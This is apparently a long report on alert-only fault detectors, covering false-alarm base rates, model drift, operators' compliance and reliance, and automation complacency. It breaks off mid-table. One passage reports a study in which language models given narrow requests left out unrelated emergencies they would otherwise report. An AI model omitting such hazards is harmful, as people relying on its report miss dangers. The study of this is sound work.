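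The best model can also depend on what each type of error costs. *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026) compares fault detectors by counting false alarms and missed stretches of faulty data. The proposed detector is cheaper than one rival only if a false alarm costs more than about half as much as a missed stretch. According to the study, real costs depend on when the first alarm comes and whether repeated alarms about one fault add to the cost.

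To interpret a false-alarm rate, an operator needs to know how many decisions the detector makes. A detector that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day. Blakely (2026) calculates in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* that, at this frequency, a rate of 0.1% produces about three false alarms a day and a rate of 1% produces about 29. The hypothetical monitor's 2% rate would produce about 58.

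A model's benchmark score can be a poor guide to how many attacks it detects. In *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026) tested models on recorded attacks against a water-treatment testbed. Their own model scored 0.77 on F1, a standard measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, and a simple neural network scored 0.72, although their model detected 15 attacks and the simple network only 5. One attack made up more than 40% of the attack data, so any model that caught it scored well.

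### When faults become rarer or the model drifts

The odds that an alert is correct depend on the detector's hit rate and false-alarm rate, but also on the base rate of faults, which varies from plant to plant. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors* lists one plant-fault dataset in which 30% of the examples are anomalies. An alert from the hypothetical monitor would have very different odds of being correct on such data.

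| Base rate | Alerts that are real | Silences that hide a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 95% | 1 in 24 |
| 0.5% (1 in 200) | 18% | 1 in 1,950 |
| 0.05% (1 in 2,000) | 2% | 1 in 19,600 |

When faults become rarer, an alert is less likely to be real and a silence is more likely to be correct, even if the detector hasn't changed. A plant that improves its maintenance will therefore find that a smaller share of its alerts are real. A buyer who relies on results from test data with many faults will also expect too much of the detector's alerts. Löwenmark and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their test of an alarm-writing agent based on a language model. The agent produced meaningful alarms 75% of the time on their annotated data, far more often than existing systems, but they note that existing systems would probably also do better on data with more faults.

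Even a very sensitive detector can give mostly false alarms when the event it detects is rare. Parasuraman and Hancock, in a chapter on collision warnings for cars in Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999), describe a system with a *d*′ of 5, which detects 99.23% of impending collisions and gives a false alarm in only 0.5% of other cases. If 1 case in 1,000 is an impending collision, only one alarm in six is real. At 1 in 10,000, it is one in 50. They suggest that designers first choose the lowest acceptable share of real alarms, then raise the threshold to reach it. To make 80% of alarms real at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, their method would lower detection to about 93%, so the system would miss roughly nine times as many impending collisions.

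Model drift is a loss of accuracy as conditions move away from those in the training data, for example because a sensor ages or the plant changes how it runs a pump. When Koistinen and colleagues applied a model trained on 2015 data to data from 2017, it gave three to four false alarms an hour, repeatedly from the same few sensors. Resetting the threshold with the 2017 data kept false alarms at the intended rate in 2019, but the model could no longer detect attacks effectively. A new model trained on the 2017 data also could not detect them effectively.

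This result is worrying because operators notice false alarms and complain about them, but they would hardly notice a fall in the hit rate. Suppose the hypothetical monitor drifts until it detects only 30% of faults, with false alarms still at 2%. Over 10,000 checks, it sends 214 alerts instead of 244. About 1 silence in 280 now hides a fault, so 99.6% of silences are still correct. The technician would have little reason to suspect that the system now misses 70% of faults.

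Some companies add drift detectors, which compare incoming data with a reference sample and send an alert when the two differ. These are alert-only systems too, and they also give false alarms. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring and found that one common measure, the population stability index, gave frequent false alarms on batches of fewer than about 200 samples. Drift detectors can also miss a change in what the data mean, such as a new kind of fault that produces familiar readings.

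### Faults and sensors that silence does not cover

The figure of 1 in 1,950 assumes that the system detects 90% of all faults. Engineers can measure the detection rate only on faults in the test data, and it may be close to zero for a type of fault missing from the model's training data. A model that sorts readings into "healthy" and a few known faults has to assign a new fault to one of those categories, possibly "healthy". *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025) therefore trains a model to recognise when a case fits none of its categories. Models trained only on normal operation can also flag some new faults, if those faults change a reading the system collects.

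A high detection rate in a simulator is weak grounds for trusting a detector's silence in a real plant, because the performance may not carry over even for a known type of disturbance. Blakely added the same kinds of artificial disturbance to data from a simulated chemical plant and from a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium. With false alarms limited to 0.1%, the best of the classical statistical detectors flagged essentially all the readings affected by an artificial flow oscillation in the simulator, but only 6% in the real loop. These are shares of readings, so the detector could still have noticed the disturbance at some point. The two processes also differ in ways other than one being simulated, and the disturbances imitate attacks, not wear.

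Silence can also come from a broken sensor. *Tureis* (2026), a study of smart-home devices, describes "stuck-at" faults, in which a sensor keeps repeating one value. If that value is in the normal range, a fixed limit will never trigger an alert. In Blakely's tests, a detector that looks for sudden changes ranked frozen readings as less suspicious than normal ones, because a working sensor's readings always contain some noise. Detectors that compare each reading with the sensor's usual value did not make this mistake, but the frozen values in that test were far from normal.

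The fault may also lie between the sensor and the screen. *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry* (2026) notes that software can lose a reading, replace it or resend an old one, and that operators usually cannot audit the path a reading took. Blakely tested deliberate tampering of this kind by replaying earlier readings in place of live ones. With false alarms limited to 0.1%, even the best detector of each type flagged practically none of the replayed data, in either the simulator or the real loop. This is unsurprising, since the replayed readings were genuine records of a healthy process.

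Comparing neighbouring sensors can help operators tell a leak from a sensor fault. In the simulated water network of *A Multivariate Statistical Framework for Detection, Classification and Pre-localization of Anomalies*, leaks of 1.6 cubic metres an hour or more almost always pushed several sensors out of range, so a single deviating sensor probably meant a sensor fault. But this method starts from a deviation, so a pressure sensor stuck at a normal value gives the utility nothing to investigate until the pressure around it changes.

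### Conditions the model was not asked to report

A conventional bearing monitor scores the bearing and cannot report a leaking seal. Language models seem less limited, since they can describe anything in the text or image they receive. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested whether a narrow request makes them leave out dangerous findings they would otherwise report.

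Shin wrote 64 short radiology scenarios, each combining a lung nodule with an unrelated emergency such as a collapsed lung under pressure. Four models received each scenario with three instructions. They reported the emergency almost every time when asked for all clinically significant findings. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the emergency in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. None reported the emergency when told to report only the nodule and mention nothing else. Two language models judged the answers and agreed closely.

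The result for the third instruction is the least surprising, because the models followed it. The result for the work-up request is more troubling, because that request didn't forbid anything and resembles how a plant might use such a tool. In a repeat of that test, the models completed the work-up in 91% of cases, so an evaluation that scored only the nodule would have given them high marks.

Larger or newer models did not reliably do better. On 24 of the scenarios, GPT-5 never reported the emergency under either narrow instruction, though many of its answers were empty and only nine pairs were usable for the work-up request. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported it in at most 9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception, reporting it in 83% to 96% of cases, and in 96% even when the instruction forbade other findings and safety warnings. The effect was weaker in 36 driving scenarios with more obvious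 hazards, such as a child entering the road. When asked about the vehicle ahead, the original four models reported the hazard in 58% to 97% of these cases.

Shin's scenarios were artificial and none came from industry, so the percentages cannot be used to predict how often a maintenance assistant would omit a fault. But an engineer could easily repeat the comparison in a plant by giving the assistant the same maintenance records twice, once with its usual narrow request and once with a request for anything that looks dangerous.

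As a remedy, Shin also had a second model review the same scenario for omissions. GPT-4o mini alone had reported none of the 24 emergencies. The reviewer caught all of them, but it also raised a false alert in 3 of 24 scenarios without an emergency. If a reviewer performed equally well on the hypothetical pumps, where 1 check in 200 involves a fault, it would miss no faults, but only about 4% of its alerts would be real.

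## Compliance and reliance: two ways of depending on alerts

An operator can depend on an alert-only system by responding when it alerts, or by taking no action or precaution while it is silent. Joachim Meyer calls the first compliance and the second reliance. He proposed the distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) and developed it in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004).

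Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) conclude in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning* that compliance should depend only on the share of alerts that are real (the positive predictive value), and reliance only on the share of silences that are correct. In the earlier cost example, checking a pump is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above about 1%. That chance is 18% after an alert from the hypothetical monitor, so the technician should go and look, and about 0.05% after a silence, so the technician should move on.

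Following this rule can mean relying on a failing monitor. Even if the monitor drifts until it misses 70% of faults, the chance of a fault when it gives no alert is only about 0.4%. Skipping the check on any one pump without an alert is still cheaper, even though the plant now gets no warning of most faults.

### Too little of one and too much of the other

An operator can show too little compliance with alerts and too much reliance on the system to send them. Suppose a water utility's burst detector sends an alert at 2 a.m. The last four were false alarms, so the control-room operator leaves this one until morning, and a real burst floods a street. The same operator relies on the software to check the night inflows of the other districts, and stopped checking them months ago. In one of those districts, a flow meter has frozen at a normal value, so the software sends no alert and a second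 burst goes unnoticed.

The operator distrusts the system's alerts but takes the absence of an alert to mean that there is no burst, so a manager who concluded that the operator "doesn't trust the system" would be only partly correct. Raising the alert threshold would make each alert more believable, but the system would then miss more bursts, and this operator has no other way of noticing them.

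Trust is an attitude, while compliance and reliance are behaviours. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016) conclude in their review, *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, that a given level of trust does not lead to any one behaviour. They cite people who reported high trust and then chose to work manually, and others who reported low trust but still used poor automation, particularly when they were busy. A control-room operator with a hundred districts to watch may think little of the burst detector but rely on it anyway for lack of time, which a staff survey about trust would not reveal.

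### Experiments that separate misses from false alarms

In Meyer's 2001 experiment, students sorted items in a task that resembled running a production line, with a warning indicator to help them. Meyer varied how valid the warnings were and how close to the item they appeared. The students partly adjusted to the validity of the warnings, but kept responding to invalid ones until the end of the experiment. They found invalid warnings especially hard to ignore when the display combined the warning with the reading being judged.

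Later researchers built aids that made mostly one kind of error. *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) reports two experiments in which 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots, flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched for system failures. False alarms were associated with poorer handling of the failures, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance are "relatively independent".

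In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) added eye tracking to a similar task. They divided 39 student pilots into four groups. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and the other two had aids that were 60% reliable. One of the unreliable aids made three false alarms and one miss, and the other made three misses and one false alarm. Each pilot faced ten system failures, some during simple flying and others while inspecting a target.

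| Aid | Gaze time on gauges, quiet periods | Delay from alert to first look, busy periods | Failures detected, busy periods | Response time, busy periods | Response time, quiet periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | n/a | 92% | 11.5 s | 7.2 s |
| Perfect | 6% | 4.5 s | 100% | 4.8 s | 2.2 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 11% | 16 s | 42% | 23.3 s | 3.0 s |
| Prone to misses | 19% | 4.0 s | 58% | 14.8 s | 3.4 s |

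Pilots whose aid tended to miss failures looked at the gauges more than anyone else, which is low reliance, but they looked as promptly after an alert as pilots with a perfect aid. With an aid prone to false alarms, pilots took about four times as long to look after an alert. False alarms also seem to have reduced reliance, because these pilots spent about twice as long on the gauges as those with the perfect aid, even though their aid flagged nearly every failure. With about ten pilots to a group and so few errors, the smaller differences in the table are weak evidence.

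Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) made the errors far more frequent to get a stronger test in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a report that became a journal article in 2007. In their experiment, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while checking whether the reading on a deliberately awkward gauge had left a permitted range that changed every 30 seconds. After practice, each student did 80 trials, half of which contained a failure. One group had no aid. The other groups had an aid that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses, and the researchers told them which kind they had. Each imperfect aid was right in 48 of the 80 trials.

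| Aid | Alerts that were real | Silences that were correct | Response time after a real alert | Agreement with real alerts | Agreement with correct silences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 0.41 s | 96% | 93% |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 | 1.69 s | 93% | 92% |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 8 | 40 of 72 | 0.37 s | 100% | 82% |

Misses did not harm compliance, as students with the miss-prone aid responded to its rare alerts as fast as those with a perfect aid. They accepted its silence in only 5% of the cases it missed. Students whose aid gave false alarms agreed with 35% of those alarms. They also took four times as long to respond to real alerts as the group with the perfect aid, and longer than the 0.91 seconds that students without an aid needed in comparable trials.

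### Whether false alarms damage reliance too

The main evidence that false alarms reduce reliance is tracking error on the joystick task, which Dixon and colleagues measured in the first seconds of each trial, before any failure or alert. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so its users could safely have ignored the gauge until it alerted them. Yet their tracking error averaged 243, against 182 with the miss-prone aid and roughly 100 to 130 with a perfect aid or none. The difference between the two imperfect aids was not statistically significant, but both groups were evidently watching the gauge.

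Students may have glanced at the gauge early simply to prepare, since this aid gave an alert in 72 of 80 trials and a question was almost certain to come. Dixon and colleagues consider this and treat the slow responses as evidence against it, because preparation should have made people faster. The false alarms took up some of the students' attention but hardly changed what they decided when no alert came. When the aid was correctly silent, they agreed with it 92% of the time, almost exactly as often as students with the perfect aid.

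Wiczorek and colleagues avoided this problem. They asked 60 students to find the digit 3 in blurred grids, half of which contained one. A red or green cue appeared before each image, so there was nothing to inspect in advance. They varied the accuracy of the red and green cues separately and measured how far each cue shifted a student's readiness to report a target from its level without a cue. Lowering the accuracy of the green cues from 95% to 75% did not change compliance with the red ones. But when the accuracy of the red cues was lowered by the same amount, students stopped using the green ones, although these were right 90% of the time in both conditions.

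False alarms can damage reliance, while misses seem not to affect compliance. Researchers disagree about why. One suggestion is that false alarms are easier to notice, but the students in the digit experiment saw a cue on every trial and learned each time whether their answer was right, which should have made misses just as noticeable. In a simulated baggage-screening task, *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation* also found faster responses to targets with a miss-prone aid than with a false-alarm-prone one, and earlier work had found the same kind of difference even when the two kinds of error looked alike. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of missing something, so any doubt about the system makes them check for themselves. They cite an experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which a few misses were enough to reduce reliance, whereas compliance fell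 only after a larger drop in the share of real alerts.

This may not carry over to industry. Drnec and colleagues report that the share of alerts that are real strongly affects reliance only when it is below about 75%. For the hypothetical pump monitor it is 18%, so technicians would be expected to put little faith in the monitor's silence and keep checking the pumps. But a check in the plant takes far longer than the glance needed in the laboratory, and it nearly always finds nothing, whereas half the laboratory trials contain something to find. A technician could easily doubt the silence and still skip the check.

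### The cry-wolf effect

People who experience many false alarms respond more slowly to later alerts, or stop responding. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, a phrase Breznitz used as the title of a 1984 book on false alarms. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) traces the problem to the low thresholds that designers set to avoid misses.

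A slower response can be acceptable, because an alert-only design needs the operator to check before acting, and checking takes time. For busy pilots, false alarms added about 19 seconds to the average response. Using eye-tracking data, Wickens and colleagues attribute about 11.5 seconds of this to a later first look and the remaining 7 or so to extra checking of the gauges. A designer would hope for this extra checking from a sceptical operator. The later first look is the harmful part, and these pilots missed more than half of the failures.

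Some people respond to unreliable alarms by probability matching, which Bliss, Gilson and Deaton described in 1995. If 75% of alarms are real, these people respond to about 75% of them. Others respond to all of them or to none. Matching is a poor strategy unless the operator can pick out the real alerts. Of the hypothetical pump monitor's 244 alerts, 45 are real. A technician who matched would investigate about 45 alerts and, choosing at random, would find about 8 of the 45 faults. With the same costs as before, this would cost about €210,000, compared with €35,000 for investigating every alert and €250,000 for investigating none. Selective responding becomes much more sensible if the technician can use a vibration trend or a noise from the pump to choose.

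False alarms reduce compliance less predictably than the phrase "cry wolf" suggests. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, Song and Wolfe (2026) showed licensed drivers short dashcam videos, some with warning beeps. In the first experiment, with 46 drivers, every video contained a hazard, and the beeps were sometimes absent but never false. Drivers located hazards faster when they heard a beep. In the second, with 48 other drivers, only half the videos contained a hazard and some beeps were false. The presence or absence of a beep correctly indicated whether there was a hazard 80% of the time for one group and 50% of the time for the other, which is no better than chance. Neither group detected hazards faster or more accurately than without beeps, and the more accurate warnings helped no more than the less accurate ones.

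Drivers did not use the better warnings more, though on a simple view of compliance they should have. Song and Wolfe suggest that people may tolerate a certain number of false alarms in a session, rather than a certain rate, and that even the better system, which had 20, exceeded that number. Other possible explanations are that drivers answered correctly about 93% of the time, which left little room for a warning to help, and that hazards were rarer than in the first experiment.

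Song and Wolfe also cite driving-simulator studies by Maltz and Shinar and by Schwarz and Fastenmeier, in which compliance was similar despite different false-alarm rates. Participants experienced at most eight false alarms. In another simulator study, by Fu and colleagues, drivers used to an oversensitive system suffered less when it missed a critical event than drivers used to a perfectly performing one. The false alarms had taught them to ignore the system, which made its warnings less useful but kept the drivers watching the road.

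According to Song and Wolfe, drivers are more willing to keep complying when they can see why the system gave an alarm, even if no danger followed. Song and Wolfe call such alarms "unnecessary" instead of false. For the burst detector, an alert caused by a fire crew opening a hydrant would probably count as unnecessary because the inflow did rise, but one caused by a faulty flow meter would not. If the same holds in a control room, telling the operator what caused each alert could preserve some compliance without changing the detector.

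### How unreliable an aid can be and still help

In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), a synthesis of earlier experiments, Wickens and Dixon estimated that people do better without an aid when its reliability falls below about 70%. The figure is too approximate to serve well as a minimum standard, but it is evidence that a bad aid can be worse than none.

The 70% estimate is also hard to apply where faults are rare. Reliability here means the share of all cases in which the aid is right. The hypothetical pump monitor is right in 98% of cases, yet 82% of its alerts are false. A monitor that never gave an alert would be right in 99.5%, because faults occur in only 0.5% of cases. Both easily exceed 70%, as would almost any industrial detector, because failures are typically far rarer in a working plant than in the experiments behind the estimate.

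Access to the raw data can let people benefit from an aid below the estimated limit. The pilots in the eye-tracking study could always see the gauges. In quiet periods they detected every failure, and the 60% aids cut their response time from 7.2 seconds to between 3.0 and 3.4. The same aids left them worse off than no aid only when they were busy. Song and Wolfe cite an earlier road-video experiment in which visual cues to a hazard's location were right only half the time. Detection was faster when the cues were right, but accuracy fell drastically when they were wrong. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy between working with a low-reliability aid and working alone.

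People who can see the raw data may still follow an aid when they would do better without it. Wiczorek and Meyer gave students an aid that was right 70% of the time, though the students could see every item for themselves and judge it better than the aid could. They still followed some of its advice and did worse than they had alone. People also seem to need the time to look at the data and the confidence to overrule the aid. In a plant, these depend largely on workload and on how managers respond when an operator dismisses an alert.

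### Feedback, trust and self-confidence

That experiment mainly tested a popular theory that people follow an aid when they trust it more than they trust themselves. Wiczorek and Meyer gave 80 students a quality-control task in which they sorted out faulty products by the length of bars on a screen. The students first worked alone. Then half got an aid whose "sort out" and "pass" advice was right 90% of the time, and the other half got one that was right 70% of the time. Within each half, some students learned after every decision whether it had been right.

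The researchers measured sensitivity (*d*′), which averaged 1.79 when the students worked alone.

| Aid | *d*′ of the aid alone | *d*′ of student and aid, with feedback | *d*′ of student and aid, without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% correct | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 70% correct | 1.05 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Without feedback, students used the good aid so little that they did not do significantly better than they did alone. Feedback increased both their compliance and their reliance and brought their performance close to the aid's, though they would still have done slightly better by always obeying it. Feedback did not help students with the poor aid to ignore it.

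The results gave the theory little support. After working alone, students rated their confidence in their own decisions at 3.5 out of 5. After training, they rated their trust in the good aid at about the same level, 3.4, although it was much better at the task than they were. Students with the poor aid trusted it less than they trusted themselves but still used it. Confidence did not predict compliance, reliance or performance. Trust after training predicted reliance only weakly (a correlation of 0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation between students) and did not predict compliance. Feedback changed what students did without significantly changing their reported trust in the aid.

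Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people treat an aid as a teammate, and so feel they should take some advice even from a bad aid and contribute something themselves even when the aid is good. This would explain why students both overused and underused aids in the same task. Under-use of good aids is common elsewhere too. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people worked with an aid that had a *d*′ of 3 and showed how certain it was of each judgement, but they still combined its information with their own much less efficiently than pairs of people do.

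A plant can give its technicians only part of the feedback these students had. It can tell them what each inspection after an alert found, which would help them judge when to comply. But staff seldom inspect a pump that has sent no alert, so the plant can tell them little about when to rely on silence.

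## Automation complacency: the evidence from monitoring tasks

A technician who skips pump inspections while the monitor shows no alerts rarely finds out whether that was wise. In experiments on automation complacency, researchers choose when the system will miss a fault, so they can count how many people notice. Psychologists have run these experiments since the late 1980s, mostly with simulated cockpits, but they still disagree about whether the results show a human failing or a sensible use of time.

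### What counts as complacency

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system too little, and so missing its failures or noticing them late. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, find three elements in most definitions: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some optimal or normal rate, and performs worse as a result.

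Suppose a technician should check a pump's vibration trend once a week. A technician who does so isn't complacent, even if a bearing fails the day after a check. One who checks only monthly, and so misses a cracked bearing, is complacent. If the monitor misses nothing all year, the technician who checks monthly is harder to classify, because the checks are too rare but no harm has followed.

Even without automation, people detect fewer rare signals the longer they keep watch, an effect called the vigilance decrement. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half-hour. According to Grier et al. (2003), only 2% to 5% of events in typical laboratory vigilance tasks are signals, and the share may be lower in real work. People in these tasks usually only watch, whereas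 complacency appears when they have other work as well.

Fatigue doesn't necessarily make people complacent. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*, had people run a simulated process with an automated aid, once by day and once at night after more than 20 hours awake. When short of sleep, they checked the aid more carefully, but as a result they did worse on a secondary task and had more trouble when they had to take over from the aid.

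Complacency also differs from carelessness, though people at work often confuse the two. Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (2026) quotes a seafarer who complained in a survey that crews "are becoming lazy because they expect an alarm on absolutely everything". The experiments study something close to this expectation of an alarm. The charge of laziness is a guess about character, and it doesn't fit the experiments well because the people who missed failures were usually busy with something else.

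### The 1993 experiment

Most later work starts from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people took part in two experiments, each with four 30-minute sessions. In the three-task experiment, they used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred and manually pumped fuel between tanks to hold the main tanks at a set level. They also supervised software that monitored four temperature and pressure gauges.

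*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the three-task experiment, which involved 24 people, in more detail. A gauge's pointer shifted off centre sixteen times every ten minutes. If the automation caught the fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected the pointer within four seconds. If the automation missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had to notice the pointer and press a key. A fault that nobody noticed disappeared after ten seconds.

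Unlike an alert-only system, this automation repaired the faults it found. But when it missed one, the person was in the same position as a technician who gets no alert about a failing bearing. The indicator light was normal, and only the underlying reading could reveal the fault.

For one group, the automation's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in each ten-minute block (87.5%) for half of this group and 9 of the 16 (56.25%) for the rest. For the other group, reliability alternated between these two levels from block to block. The researchers expected constant reliability to cause complacency, on the theory that people form an early view of how a device behaves and then stop revising it.

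People whose automation varied in reliability caught 82% of the faults it missed, while people whose automation had constant reliability caught 33%. The difference became clear after about 20 minutes. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes of the final session, the constant-reliability group improved but still did worse than the other group.

Before that shutdown, the automation caught about 72% of faults on average for both groups. Given the two catch rates, roughly 19% of all faults got past both the automation and the person under constant reliability, nearly four times the 5% under varying reliability.

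Time on watch and skill cannot explain the difference, because both groups worked equally long and both detected faults well when they monitored the gauges without automation. The rarity of the automation's misses doesn't seem to explain it either. People with 56.25% reliable automation had seven misses to find in each block and those with 87.5% had two, yet the two subgroups did not differ significantly. This comparison is weak because it involves only part of a sample of 24. Merritt and colleagues cite a later experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than they detected without automation.

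In the other experiment, monitoring was the only task, and people detected nearly every failure however reliable the automation was. Complacency therefore seems to come from competition for attention, not from automation alone. A control-room operator who watched a single district's inflow all night would be fairly safe from it, but a utility might not be able to afford to employ someone just for that.

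### An early null result and rarer failures

In 1989, Thackray and Touchstone looked for complacency and did not find it. Their participants spent two hours on a simulated air traffic control task, some of them with an aid that reported when two aircraft were on course to come too close. The aid failed twice, once early and once late. Compared with people without the aid, those who had it responded more slowly to the early failure but did not miss more conflicts, and they had become faster by the late failure.

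This aid was closer to an alert-only system than the automation in the 1993 study, because it reported conflicts and left the response to a person. The null result would be strong evidence against complacency with alerts if the participants had had other work to do. But they had only one display to watch, and people in the 1993 study monitored well under that condition.

Failures were unrealistically frequent in the 1993 design. Even the better automation missed a fault every five minutes, and a pump monitor that bad would not stay in use for long. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) reduced the failures to one in a half-hour session. Among people who also had the tracking and fuel tasks, fewer noticed the failure when it came in the last ten minutes than when it came in the first ten. This result was important because a complacency effect that disappeared as failures became rare would matter little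 to industry. It also makes complacency harder to separate from the vigilance decrement, since here detection did fall with time on watch.

Even one failure in half an hour is far more than operators encounter at work. The hypothetical pump monitor missed five faults in 10,000 checks. No laboratory session is long enough to reproduce so low a rate, so estimates of how people behave when the system fails once or twice a year are extrapolations. The 1992 report also extrapolates when it suggests that complacency could still limit performance with automation that is 99% to 100% reliable. This is plausible, but the experiment cannot establish how large the effect would be.

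### Pilots, controllers and where people look

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that both experts and beginners become complacent. For example, Galster and Parasuraman (2001) had general-aviation pilots fly a simulator with and without an automated engine-alerting system of the kind used in airliners. The pilots detected fewer engine malfunctions with the system than when they monitored the engines themselves.

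Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested experienced air traffic controllers with an aid that pointed out upcoming conflicts. When the aid was reliable, controllers performed better and found the work less demanding. When it missed a conflict, they were worse at finding that conflict than when they worked without the aid. Of the early studies, this one is the most relevant to control rooms because the participants were professionals, the aid only informed them, and its error was a miss. The study does not show that the aid was harmful overall, since the aid helped on every normal run and hindered controllers only when it failed.

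Eye movements give some idea of what happens before a miss. According to Merritt and colleagues, operators who missed automation errors looked less at the part of the screen showing the automated process than those who caught them. The student pilots in the drone simulator likewise looked at the gauges less with a perfect aid than with none.

Two groups of researchers tested whether operators were simply looking in the wrong place by putting the monitoring display in the centre of the screen, where people were already looking to do the tracking task. Detection did not recover. Merritt and colleagues conclude that people had withdrawn their attention from the automated task, rather than just looking away from it. A busy technician may therefore take nothing in from a vibration trend, even if the plant prints it beside the alert list where it is easy to see.

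Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that practice alone does not overcome complacency either. This makes sense because practice improves a person's ability to recognise a fault, which the participants could already do when they had no other task. It also gives them more experience of a system that usually works, and so more reason to rely on it.

Some people may be more prone to complacency than others, and Merritt and colleagues developed a questionnaire to measure this. A scale from 1993 had asked, among other things, whether respondents felt safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller. The new scale asks about using automation to lighten a heavy workload and about monitoring the automation. Among 475 online respondents, only the monitoring questions predicted how often people said they would check an automated system in imagined situations (a correlation of 0.42 in magnitude,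 or about 18% of the variation). Both measures are self-reported, so a plant would have little reason to select technicians with this questionnaire.

### Moray's objection: rarely checking may be right

The engineering psychologist Neville Moray argued in the early 2000s that these experiments had not demonstrated complacency. To show that someone monitors too little, a researcher first has to establish how much monitoring would be right. A person with several tasks can check each only now and then, so even someone who divides their time perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault appears. Catching every fault would take constant attention and leave no time for the other tasks, so a missed fault is not evidence of bad monitoring.

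A calculation for a factory shows how strong this point is. Suppose that a full round of the pumps costs €500 in labour, a fault that the monitor misses costs €100 for every day it stays undetected, and the monitor misses *m* faults a year. If the technician makes a round every *T* days, a missed fault waits *T*/2 days on average, and the yearly cost is

365 × 500 / *T* + *m* × 100 × *T* / 2

The first part falls as rounds become less frequent and the second part rises. The total is lowest when the two are equal, at

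*T* = √(365,000 / 100*m*)

| Misses per year | Best interval between rounds | Average wait for a missed fault | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 days | 10 days | €19,100 |
| 1 | 60 days | 30 days | €6,000 |

When the monitor becomes ten times better, the technician should make about a third as many rounds, so each fault the monitor misses goes undetected three times as long. An investigator examining one such fault might well call the technician complacent, even though making fewer rounds is the best policy and the plant's total cost has fallen by two-thirds.

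The instructions in the three-task experiment strengthen Moray's case. The researchers told participants to focus on tracking and fuel because the gauges would be automated, but also warned them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed. The researchers did not say how much a missed fault mattered compared with a drifting target, so participants had to work out the right balance themselves.

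Defenders of the concept can point to the same data, in which people whose automation varied in reliability caught far more failures than the constant-reliability group but did not differ significantly from it in tracking. If the constant-reliability group had been dividing its attention as well as possible, watching the gauges more closely should have worsened performance elsewhere. A sample of 24 could easily hide a small decline, but the gain in failures caught was large. It is also hard to justify not monitoring automation that misses seven faults in sixteen, yet the people who had that automation did no better than the rest of the constant-reliability group.

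In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson tried to settle the matter by calculating the best way to divide attention in this kind of flight simulation. The optimal pattern of looking was the same however reliable the automation was. They applied the model to data from an earlier experiment and found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others, as the complacency account predicts. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made it less efficient. The study supports Moray on method, because it compares behaviour with an explicit standard, but leaves the substance of the dispute open.

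According to Merritt and colleagues, Parasuraman and Manzey accept that moving attention to manual tasks can be rational when the automation is very reliable. Even then, this complacency can delay or prevent the discovery of the system's errors.

A more practical difficulty in a plant is that nobody knows *m*. To choose a 60-day interval, the technician in the example has to know that the monitor misses about one fault a year, and the main way to learn this is to inspect pumps that have sent no alert. Checking a reliable system rarely is rational as long as someone keeps verifying that it is still reliable. If the monitor drifts back to ten misses a year while the rounds stay 60 days apart, the yearly cost rises to about €33,000, against €19,100 with the right interval.

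### When a better system leaves more faults uncaught

Whether less checking does harm depends on how much the system has improved. Suppose a plant's old monitor misses 10 faults a year and the technicians, who distrust it, catch 80% of those themselves, so two go undetected. The plant then buys a better monitor, which seems so reliable that the technicians' catch rate falls to 30%.

| Monitor | Faults it misses per year | Share of those the technicians catch | Faults nobody catches in time |
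|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 10 | 80% | 2 |
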